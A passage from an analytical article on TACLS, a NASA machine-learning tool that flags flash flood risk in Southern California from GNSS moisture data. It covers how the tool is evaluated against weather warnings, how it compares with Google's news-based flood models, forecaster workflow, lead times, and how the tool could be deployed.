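The drawback is that the model learns the forecasters' errors and local habits along with their knowledge. For example, the forecast office for Austin and San Antonio gives all of its flash flood warnings a damage grade of at least "considerable" so that they always set off alerts on mobile phones. Most warnings elsewhere lack that grade. The office does this because the area is prone to flash floods, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Review of the National Weather Service's Actions to Support Kerr County* (2026). A model trained on damage grades from several offices would predict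 more danger around Austin partly because of this policy. Nothing suggests that TACLS uses the grades, but offices may also differ in how readily they issue warnings, which would directly affect its labels.

A more serious problem is that a test based on warnings penalizes TACLS for catching floods that forecasters miss. NASA writes that the system locates evidence that meteorologists "may otherwise miss". Suppose it flags a canyon, the forecaster sees nothing on radar and issues no warning, and the canyon floods. The team built TACLS for such cases, yet the test would count the flag as a false alarm. If the forecaster instead warns for a canyon that stays dry, the test would count the same mistake by the model as a correct prediction. A model can at best equal the forecasters on such a test, even if it predicts floods better than they do.

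The 93% hit rate is for warnings, so how many floods TACLS would catch is still unknown. Suppose forecasters issued 100 warnings, 60 of which were followed by floods, and another 20 floods came without a warning. The model would flag 93 of the warnings. If the seven it missed were all followed by floods, and it also missed every unwarned flood, it would catch 53 of the 80 floods, or 66%. If none of the seven was followed by a flood, and it flagged every unwarned flood, it would catch all 80.

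In a recent thesis, *Short-Range Forecasting of Flash Flood Warnings with Deep Learning*, Chladny (2026) used warning polygons to train a U-Net, a neural network that turns a stack of input maps into an output map, to predict where the Weather Service would issue flash flood warnings. The inputs were quite different from those of TACLS and included radar-based precipitation, streamflow estimates from FLASH, land cover and data from a high-resolution weather model, all from the warm seasons of 2021 to 2025. Chladny made separate predictions for the present, one hour ahead and two hours ahead, across the contiguous United States.

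The models' predictions often covered the right general area but frequently extended beyond the polygons. The models did worse in regions where flash floods are less common. Their scores improved when Chladny compared their predictions with other Weather Service flood products, which suggests that they had detected signs of flooding in general, not only flash floods. Some apparent false alarms may therefore have been places with a real flood threat that were under a different kind of alert.

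Chladny concludes that the limits of the polygons strongly influenced the errors and recommends labels that better represent the physical flood. TACLS lacks the rain and streamflow data, so these limits probably affect it at least as much. However, the thesis covers only warm seasons, so it cannot show how well warnings work as labels for atmospheric rivers in winter.

### How well the warnings match floods

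The distinction would hardly matter if nearly every warning preceded a flood and nearly every flood had a warning. The Weather Service tracks how often warnings and floods match, using the same measures as the table above. As part of a congressionally ordered study of gaps in radar coverage, the Commerce Department charted the Weather Service's hit rate for floods, false alarm ratio and critical success index for 2008 to 2016.

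Google Research scored the Weather Service's flash flood warnings the same way it scored its own flood model, to give the model a benchmark. It converted the warnings to a grid of 20 by 20 km cells and 24-hour periods, then compared them with flood records. The warnings had a recall, or hit rate, of 22%, meaning that 22% of the recorded floods had a matching warning. Their precision, which is one minus the false alarm ratio, was 44%, meaning that 44% of the warnings matched a recorded flood.

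These scores are probably too low. Google calculated precision from floods in news reports and notes that some floods never make the news, so a correct warning can count as a false alarm. It calculated recall from the Global Disaster Alert and Coordination System (GDACS), a list of major disasters maintained by the United Nations and the European Commission. If the list includes slow river floods, for which the Weather Service issues a different warning, the recall is too low as well. The coarse grid also makes small polygons harder to score fairly.

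The 93% is TACLS's rate of agreement with the Weather Service's warnings, while the 22% is Google's estimate of the share of major floods that those warnings covered. Comparing the two figures therefore doesn't show whether TACLS is better than the forecasters. By Google's method, a model that reproduced the warnings perfectly would also score 22% and 44%.

### How Google moved from warnings to floods

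Google's researchers first compared a model with warnings, as the TACLS team did, but later changed their method. In *Reproducing flash flood warnings with Machine Learning*, Zlydenko, Cohen and colleagues (2024) sought to provide daily flash flood forecasts for regions without a warning system. They noted that existing systems rely on hydrologists who know the local basins, and that training such experts everywhere would be slow and expensive. Their model used only weather data and basin features available worldwide, and they evaluated it against American flash flood warnings. They give no scores in the abstract, but write that such models could provide reasonable warnings where none exist, even if they may not surpass a professional hydrologist.

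A year later, the group trained a model on flood reports from the Storm Events Database, NOAA's record of severe weather in the United States. *Closing the Gap in Pluvial Flash Flood Prediction* (Zlydenko, Mayo and colleagues, 2025) describes the model's accuracy as comparable to that of the Weather Service's warnings. Such a comparison requires measuring both the model and the warnings against an outside standard. The database has no good counterpart for the rest of the world, so the researchers could train only on American floods.

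*Introducing Groundsource* (Zlydenko, Mayo and Cohen, 2026) describes a dataset, built from news reports, of 2.6 million floods in more than 150 countries since 2000. The Global Disaster Alert and Coordination System (GDACS), by comparison, has about 10,000 entries. Groundsource's software collects articles in 80 languages in which flooding is a main subject and translates them into English. Gemini, Google's large language model, then separates reports of real floods from articles that only discuss warnings, policy or future risk. It works out the date of each flood from phrases such as "last Tuesday" and identifies the streets or neighborhoods, which the software matches to areas on a map.

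The dataset's size comes with some loss of accuracy. In a sample checked by hand, 60% of the floods had the right place and time. The researchers judged 82% accurate enough to be useful, for example because the date was within a day of the flood's reported peak. The dataset also included between 85% and 100% of the severe floods that GDACS recorded from 2020 to 2026.

Google's flash flood model gives a probability for the next 24 hours, so it can still work when some of its labels are off by a day. But TACLS works in five-minute steps, and a label that was off by a day would pair a flood with atmospheric conditions from the wrong day. This is a strong argument for training TACLS on warnings, which have exact times.

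Google Research reports that the resulting model performs about as well in South America and Southeast Asia as in the richest countries, and that its results in many of the countries with the most floods are similar to those of the American warnings. The researchers checked 100 alerts per continent by hand to find out how many apparent false alarms were real floods missing from the dataset. Many were, so the model's true precision is higher than the calculated one.

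The model covers only areas with more than about 100 people per square kilometre, or 40,000 per grid cell, because news reports are scarce elsewhere. This threshold would exclude much of the California desert, where monsoon storms wash out roads. Google notes on its help page that the model cannot predict floods from dam or levee failures. The researchers could not estimate recall for countries with fewer than ten floods in GDACS, including many in Africa.

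The best solution for TACLS may be to train it on warnings and test it against reported floods. The Storm Events Database already covers California, so the team could check how many reported flash floods the model flagged and how many of its flags had a reported flood nearby. The team could then score the Weather Service's warnings against the same reports. Missing reports would lower both scores, but the comparison would show whether TACLS found floods that forecasters missed. A human audit like Google's could correct for some of the missing reports.

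### The Christmas 2025 map

In March, NASA made a stronger claim about the Christmas week 2025 test, writing that TACLS had "successfully demonstrated where in California flash flooding would occur" during that week's heavy rains. However, the map published with this statement shows only the model's probabilities in red and the warned areas in blue, not any floods. SOPAC says the colors on its own similar map show the probability of "flash-flood-warning conditions".

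The map can therefore show that high probabilities coincided with warnings, but it would need stream gauge readings or reports of flooded roads and homes to show where flooding occurred. Agreement with warnings was also easier to achieve in this storm than in most, because an atmospheric river covers a wide area and forecasters had a flood watch in effect for all of San Diego County before the heaviest rain arrived. A model that marked the whole moist band would also have covered most of the warned areas. The red areas without a warning are more informative, because they show how much of the map a forecaster would have had to check unnecessarily.

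NASA also doesn't say whether the probabilities come from a single moment or the whole week. If the map combines several days, red and blue could overlap even where the model flagged an area hours after the warning. Hourly maps would show any such delay.

The Christmas storm came two years after the larger test's 2017–2023 period ended, so the team may well have finished training the model before it happened. If so, the model cannot have learned from the storm, which is an advantage over the larger test. But the Christmas test covers only one storm, and NASA published a picture of it instead of a score. NASA also calls the test a simulation, so the result does not show that forecasters could have had the map during the storm.

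### Fifteen minutes is not a lead time

NASA says TACLS takes fifteen minutes to produce a forecast. People in a canyon depend on the lead time between the warning and the flood, and a forecast produced this quickly could still come after the water has arrived. NASA also expects TACLS to help analysts decide on warnings faster and to give communities more time to prepare, but it reports no measurement of either.

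The Weather Service measures lead time from the moment it issues a warning to the start of the flood, and its goal is an average of at least 65 minutes. NOAA's *Severe weather warnings for flash floods* explains that the national average includes floods that had no warning, presumably as zero minutes. If three floods had lead times of 120 minutes, 75 minutes and none, the average would be exactly 65, and the Weather Service would meet its goal even though one of the three came without a warning.

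Lead times varied widely within one county during the Texas flood of 4 July 2025. Forecasters issued a flash flood warning at 1:14 a.m. for an area that included the town of Hunt, on the Guadalupe River. The river there reached flood stage at about 3 a.m., which gave a lead time of 106 minutes. Kerrville, about 15 km downstream, got its flash flood warning at 5:34 a.m. and reached flood stage at about 6, 26 minutes later. Forecasters had issued a river flood warning for Kerrville two hours earlier, but such warnings do not set off alerts on phones. Of the six places in the county with a river gauge, lead times met the 65-minute goal at four and missed it at one, and the sixth had no usable data.

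NOAA objected to this comparison. It told the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General that 65 minutes is a goal for the average of all warnings and cannot be used to judge a single one. NOAA's own average for the forecast office was 99 minutes, across 43 flash floods between 2 and 6 July. The inspectors replied that an average would hide the differences between communities. People in Kerrville, for example, had 26 minutes of warning. NOAA is right about what the goal means, but the inspectors' point applies to any average, including one that the TACLS team might publish.

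More moisture data would probably not have helped Kerrville much, because the floodwater came from rain that had already fallen upstream. TACLS could add lead time mainly where rain falls close to the place that floods and moisture builds up well before the rain.

The closest published evidence that TACLS could extend warning lead times is SOPAC's finding that the model recognized warning conditions before forecasters issued a warning in "a subset" of events. For example, if a forecaster warns 60 minutes before a flood and could have warned 20 minutes earlier with the model's help, the lead time would rise to 80 minutes. But SOPAC gives neither the number of early detections nor how early they were, so "a subset" could mean a tenth of the events or most of them. In the remaining events, the model found the danger no earlier than the forecasters did, or missed it.

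How the team measured "early" also matters. A simulation with past data would naturally use the time when the station recorded the moisture, but a forecaster would have received that measurement 15 to 30 minutes later. A signal that appeared 20 minutes before the warning would have reached the forecaster between five minutes before the warning and ten minutes after it.

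## How a forecaster would use it

Forecasters would usually already have signs of a flood risk before TACLS flagged it. Maxwell (2026), a forecaster in the San Diego office, recounts in *Extreme Rainfall Rates and Flash Flooding in San Diego, California, USA* that up to 36 hours before the city's flood of 22 January 2024, weather models showed 50 mm or more of rain falling in an hour, though not in the exact location. The office issued a flood watch the day before the flood, but its forecasters still had to decide where and when to issue a warning. The team built TACLS to help with such decisions.

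### What appears on the map

The flag appears in MGViz, a web-based map viewer. Forecasters can use it to track a storm and look at measurements from individual stations in near real time, according to NASA. They need the measurements because the probability alone doesn't show what produced it. If the map shows 70% over a ridge, the forecaster can check whether the wet delay has climbed for hours at several stations or has jumped at only one, which might mean a faulty instrument.

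MGViz is adapted from the Multi-Mission Geographic Information System, which JPL developed for Mars missions. In 2019, the Curiosity rover's team was using that software for daily planning, according to *Multi-Mission Geographic Information System (MMGIS)* (2019). The InSight lander's team had used it to study how the lander set down a seismometer and a heat probe, and geologists were using it to map terrain for the Mars 2020 rover before it landed. Forecasters in California also need to see readings from scattered instruments against the surrounding terrain.

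At first, MGViz was a tool for geodesists. NASA MEaSUREs' *ES3 Project Product Updates*, a flyer from May 2022, introduced it as a new platform for GNSS data and listed ground movement and water storage among the products. Bock's 2022 proposal included an upgrade to display layers that change over space and time, as moisture does. The public code also has a 3D globe and a tool that plots ground height along a line, according to NASA-AMMOS, the NASA program that publishes it. A height profile could show a forecaster whether moist air is heading for a steep slope, though NASA doesn't mention this use.

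### What the forecaster checks it against

How much a flag helps depends on what the forecaster already knows, as two warnings from the Christmas storms of 2025 show. On the morning of 24 December, the National Weather Service (2025) issued a warning for much of Ventura County, including Ojai and Simi Valley, and listed its basis as "observed". Someone had already confirmed flooding, so a moisture flag could have helped only if it had come earlier.

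That afternoon, another National Weather Service (2025) bulletin covered about 390 square kilometres in and around the mountains north of San Bernardino. It listed its basis as "radar indicated" and the expected rainfall as 0.25 to 0.75 inches (6 to 19 mm) in an hour. The damage rating was "considerable", high enough to set off alerts on phones.

If TACLS had flagged this area half an hour before the warning, the forecaster would probably have looked at radar next, to see whether rain had formed and which way it was moving. Rain gauges could confirm the radar estimate, and FLASH would show how the rain compared with flash flood guidance. A map of recent fires would be just as important, because the slopes would receive nearly 5 mm in 15 minutes at the upper end of the expected range, and that can be enough to flood burned land.

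The forecaster would also need to know where the nearest station was. An area this small may well have no station in it, and the color on the map would then be an estimate based on stations outside it.

Forecasters in San Diego and Oxnard already compare moisture measurements with weather models, as described in *National Weather Service Forecasters Use GPS Precipitable Water Vapor*. If a model predicts rising moisture but the stations do not show it, forecasters tend to question the model and hold off on a watch. If the stations show moisture continuing to rise or rising faster, forecasters issue the watch sooner. They also consider the wind, the stability of the air and the lift from mountains.

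The models they use for this comparison recently changed. On 3 November 2026, the Weather Service discontinued four forecasting systems, as Gerard (2026) reports in *Incredible rainfall causes flash flooding that leaves 2 dead in Florida*. One was the North American Mesoscale Model, whose output Moore and colleagues used to reconstruct the July 2013 storms. TACLS relies on station measurements, so the change should not affect its flags directly. But forecasters may need time to learn how much to trust the remaining models when a flag contradicts them.

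### Warn, advise or wait

After these checks, the forecaster can issue a warning, issue an advisory for less serious flooding, or wait. Waiting makes sense if radar shows no rain yet, but it uses up lead time.

The Weather Service's threshold for a warning is 80% confidence, and a flag could raise a forecaster's confidence above it. A forecaster who is 60% confident that a flash flood is coming puts the odds at 1.5 to 1. If flags are four times as common before floods as in similar storms without floods, a flag multiplies these odds by four, to 6 to 1, or 86%, which is enough for a warning.

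This calculation works only if the flag adds information the forecaster hasn't already used. SOPAC calls GNSS data "independent observational evidence", and the data are independent of radar. But by 2015, forecasters in both offices were routinely monitoring GNSS moisture, according to Moore and colleagues. If the forecaster's 60% already reflects a rising wet delay, the calculation counts the same moisture twice, and the true probability may still be close to 60%.

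### How far the comparison with automatic brakes holds

The developers make a fairly modest case for TACLS. In the 2022 proposal, Bock wrote that machine learning would "direct the attention of the human analyst". Small told NASA that a tool like this did not really exist already and that forecasters could be "a little bit quicker" with AI supplementing their monitoring.

Small compared TACLS to a car's automatic brakes, which "activate and say 'hey, pay attention to this.'" TACLS is more like the warning sound that many cars make before they brake, because a flag has no effect unless someone reads it.

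The difference also affects how sensitive each system should be. Braking hard for no reason can cause a crash, so carmakers have to avoid it even if that makes the brakes act late. An unnecessary flag takes up only a few minutes of a forecaster's time, so the team can set TACLS to flag earlier and more often. More of TACLS's alerts will probably be wrong, too, because it infers flood danger from moisture, while a car measures the distance to the next car directly.

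### Too many flags or too much trust

If a storm produced 40 flags in an eight-hour shift and each took three minutes to check, the forecaster would spend two hours checking flags and would also have to watch radar and write warnings. People who receive many false alarms tend to pay less attention to all alarms, a problem known as alarm fatigue. TACLS could reduce alarm fatigue by combining flags from neighboring stations and hiding those inside areas already under a warning.

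Forecasters could also show automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's answer despite evidence against it. Because TACLS was trained on forecasters' own warnings, its output can seem to confirm a forecaster's judgment independently even when it mostly reflects forecasters' habits.

A map with no flag may be the more dangerous case. It could mean that the air is dry, but also that a station has lost power, that a small storm is passing between stations, or that the danger comes from a recent fire. At the reported hit rate of 93%, TACLS would fail to flag 70 of every 1,000 warnings. If forecasters held back a fifth of those warnings because they saw no flag, 14 would be lost. To offset that loss, TACLS would have to prompt at least 14 useful warnings that forecasters would otherwise have missed.

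One remedy would be for MGViz to mark areas with no working station nearby, so that missing data does not look like safety.

### A new forecasting tool during Tropical Storm Hilary

A San Diego forecaster's experience during Hilary in August 2023 shows how new guidance can influence a warning. The guidance came from the Warn-on-Forecast System, an experimental NOAA system that predicts individual thunderstorms up to six hours ahead. It updates its forecasts every half hour with the latest radar and satellite data. It gives probabilities, which such systems calculate by running a weather model many times from slightly different starting conditions. For example, if a county gets heavy rain in 9 of 18 runs, the probability of heavy rain there is 50%.

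As the storm came ashore, researchers at the National Severe Storms Laboratory supplied these forecasts and discussed them with forecasters in an internal chat room. Maxwell, who was working on the storm, said it helped most to see the rainfall rates as the heaviest rain moved into San Bernardino County in the early evening of 20 August. "This gave me greater confidence in issuing flash flood warnings," Maxwell said. Tornadoes are rare in the Imperial County desert, but Sean Benedict of the Phoenix office said the forecasts, together with radar, led to a couple of severe thunderstorm warnings there that mentioned a possible tornado.

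Together with other evidence, the new guidance made forecasters in both offices more confident, much as the TACLS team hopes its flags will. However, rainfall rates are more directly related to flooding than moisture is, and these forecasters could discuss the results with the system's developers. A forecaster working alone at night might find a TACLS flag less persuasive.

The evidence is also limited, because the laboratory's account quotes satisfied users of its own system and does not compare them with forecasters who worked without it. The guidance may have led Maxwell to issue warnings earlier, but Hilary was so extreme that Maxwell might have issued them just as early without it.

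A controlled trial could measure how TACLS affects forecasters' warnings. For example, 20 forecasters could work through ten past storms as if live, with every measurement arriving after its real delay. Each forecaster would have TACLS for five of the storms, and the researchers would vary which five. They could then compare when forecasters issued warnings with and without TACLS, how many floods they caught and how many warnings were unnecessary. The trial could include very moist days without floods, to test whether forecasters warn too readily when TACLS flags an area, and a few floods that TACLS had missed, to test whether they hold back when its map is empty.

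### Is the Weather Service using it yet?

In March 2026, NASA wrote that the Weather Service was "already integrating" TACLS into its forecasting systems in Southern California. In June, NASA wrote that meteorologists were "currently working to incorporate" it. Both phrases describe unfinished work, so they don't show clear progress between the two announcements. The latest item on the NASA ESESES project news page, dated 30 June 2026, shows a map of the model's probabilities and past warnings but doesn't mention forecasters using the system. None of the three describes a warning that a forecaster issued with help from TACLS.

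The 2022 proposal set the more precise goal of reaching level 7 on NASA's technology readiness scale by the end of the third year. The scale runs from 1, for a basic idea, to 9, for technology proven in use. Level 7 requires a prototype to work in the setting where people will eventually use it, so the simulations with past storms don't meet that requirement.

The history of GNSS moisture data suggests that forecasters may start using TACLS well before the Weather Service fully integrates it. The two offices were routinely checking the moisture data by 2015, but Moore and colleagues still described adding them to AWIPS as a future goal. AWIPS, the Advanced Weather Interactive Processing System, is the Weather Service's main system for displaying weather data. Forecasters could likewise open MGViz in a browser before anyone connects it to AWIPS. Full integration would still help, because forecasters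 could easily miss TACLS's flags in a separate browser window during a storm.

### What outsiders can download

NASA's statements about public access also changed. In March, it said the training data was free to download, but in June it said the data "will be open-source", which suggests that the release was not yet complete.

Some parts are clearly available. According to the NASA ESESES project, the GNSS delay records are public, although CDDIS requires a NASA Earthdata account. The viewer's code is on GitHub under the Apache 2.0 license, so anyone can use and modify it, even commercially. The code's page, NASA-AMMOS's *MGViz* (2021), was created in March 2021, and developers were still changing the code in June 2025.

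The machine learning software is harder to find. The introduction to the MGViz repository, where Bock had promised to put it, describes only the map viewer and does not mention TACLS. SOPAC describes the labeled dataset without saying where to download it.

An outside researcher could rebuild much of this dataset from the delay records and the Weather Service's past warnings. To check the 93% result, they would also need the trained model, the list of test storms and the rules for counting a hit.

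### What another region would need

Few regions have as many suitable stations as Southern California, although SOPAC calls the approach "scalable". Covering 100,000 square kilometres at a spacing of 30 km takes about 110 stations, and halving the spacing to detect smaller storms takes four times as many. A region with few earthquakes would have had less reason to build such a network.

Mobile phone networks might offer a cheaper alternative. Matakos, Peralta and colleagues (2026), from the Finnish company Skyfora, describe using existing telecom equipment as a dense network for measuring signal delays. Many base stations already have navigation receivers because they need precise time. But their antennas may be less stable than those of geodetic stations, so the measurements would need careful checking before a forecaster relied on them.

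The stations must also send their data quickly. In 2015, only about half of the more than 1,200 continuous GPS stations in the western United States sent data in real time, according to Moore and colleagues. The region would also need a computing center that can turn the raw signals into wet delays within minutes.

A local record of warnings may be the hardest part to obtain, because a country that has never issued flash flood warnings has none to train on. Records of the floods themselves are also scarce, partly because flash floods are often over quickly, according to E&E News' *Google uses news reports, AI to forecast flash flooding*. Google's news-based dataset could supply some of the missing flood records, but its dates are too imprecise for TACLS. Such a country might do better with a simpler model that predicts whether a flood will occur, like those of Ziskin Ziv and Reuveni. They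 concluded that data from ground stations could add to existing flash flood warning systems in near real time.

The Californian model would probably still need retraining elsewhere. A precipitable water value of 35 mm, enough for heavy rain near the Mexican border, is ordinary in much of the tropics. Zhang and colleagues note that most studies of rain prediction with GNSS data use only a few stations in one area, so they offer little guidance on how well a model works in a different climate. Arizona would be a good place to start because it has the same summer monsoon and warning system, although its stations may be farther apart.

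The region would also need forecasters on duty day and night, with radar or rain gauges to check each flag against. Where no forecast office has that staff and equipment, a model that sends alerts directly to the public would be more useful, but it would need a much lower rate of false alarms than one whose flags a forecaster reviews.
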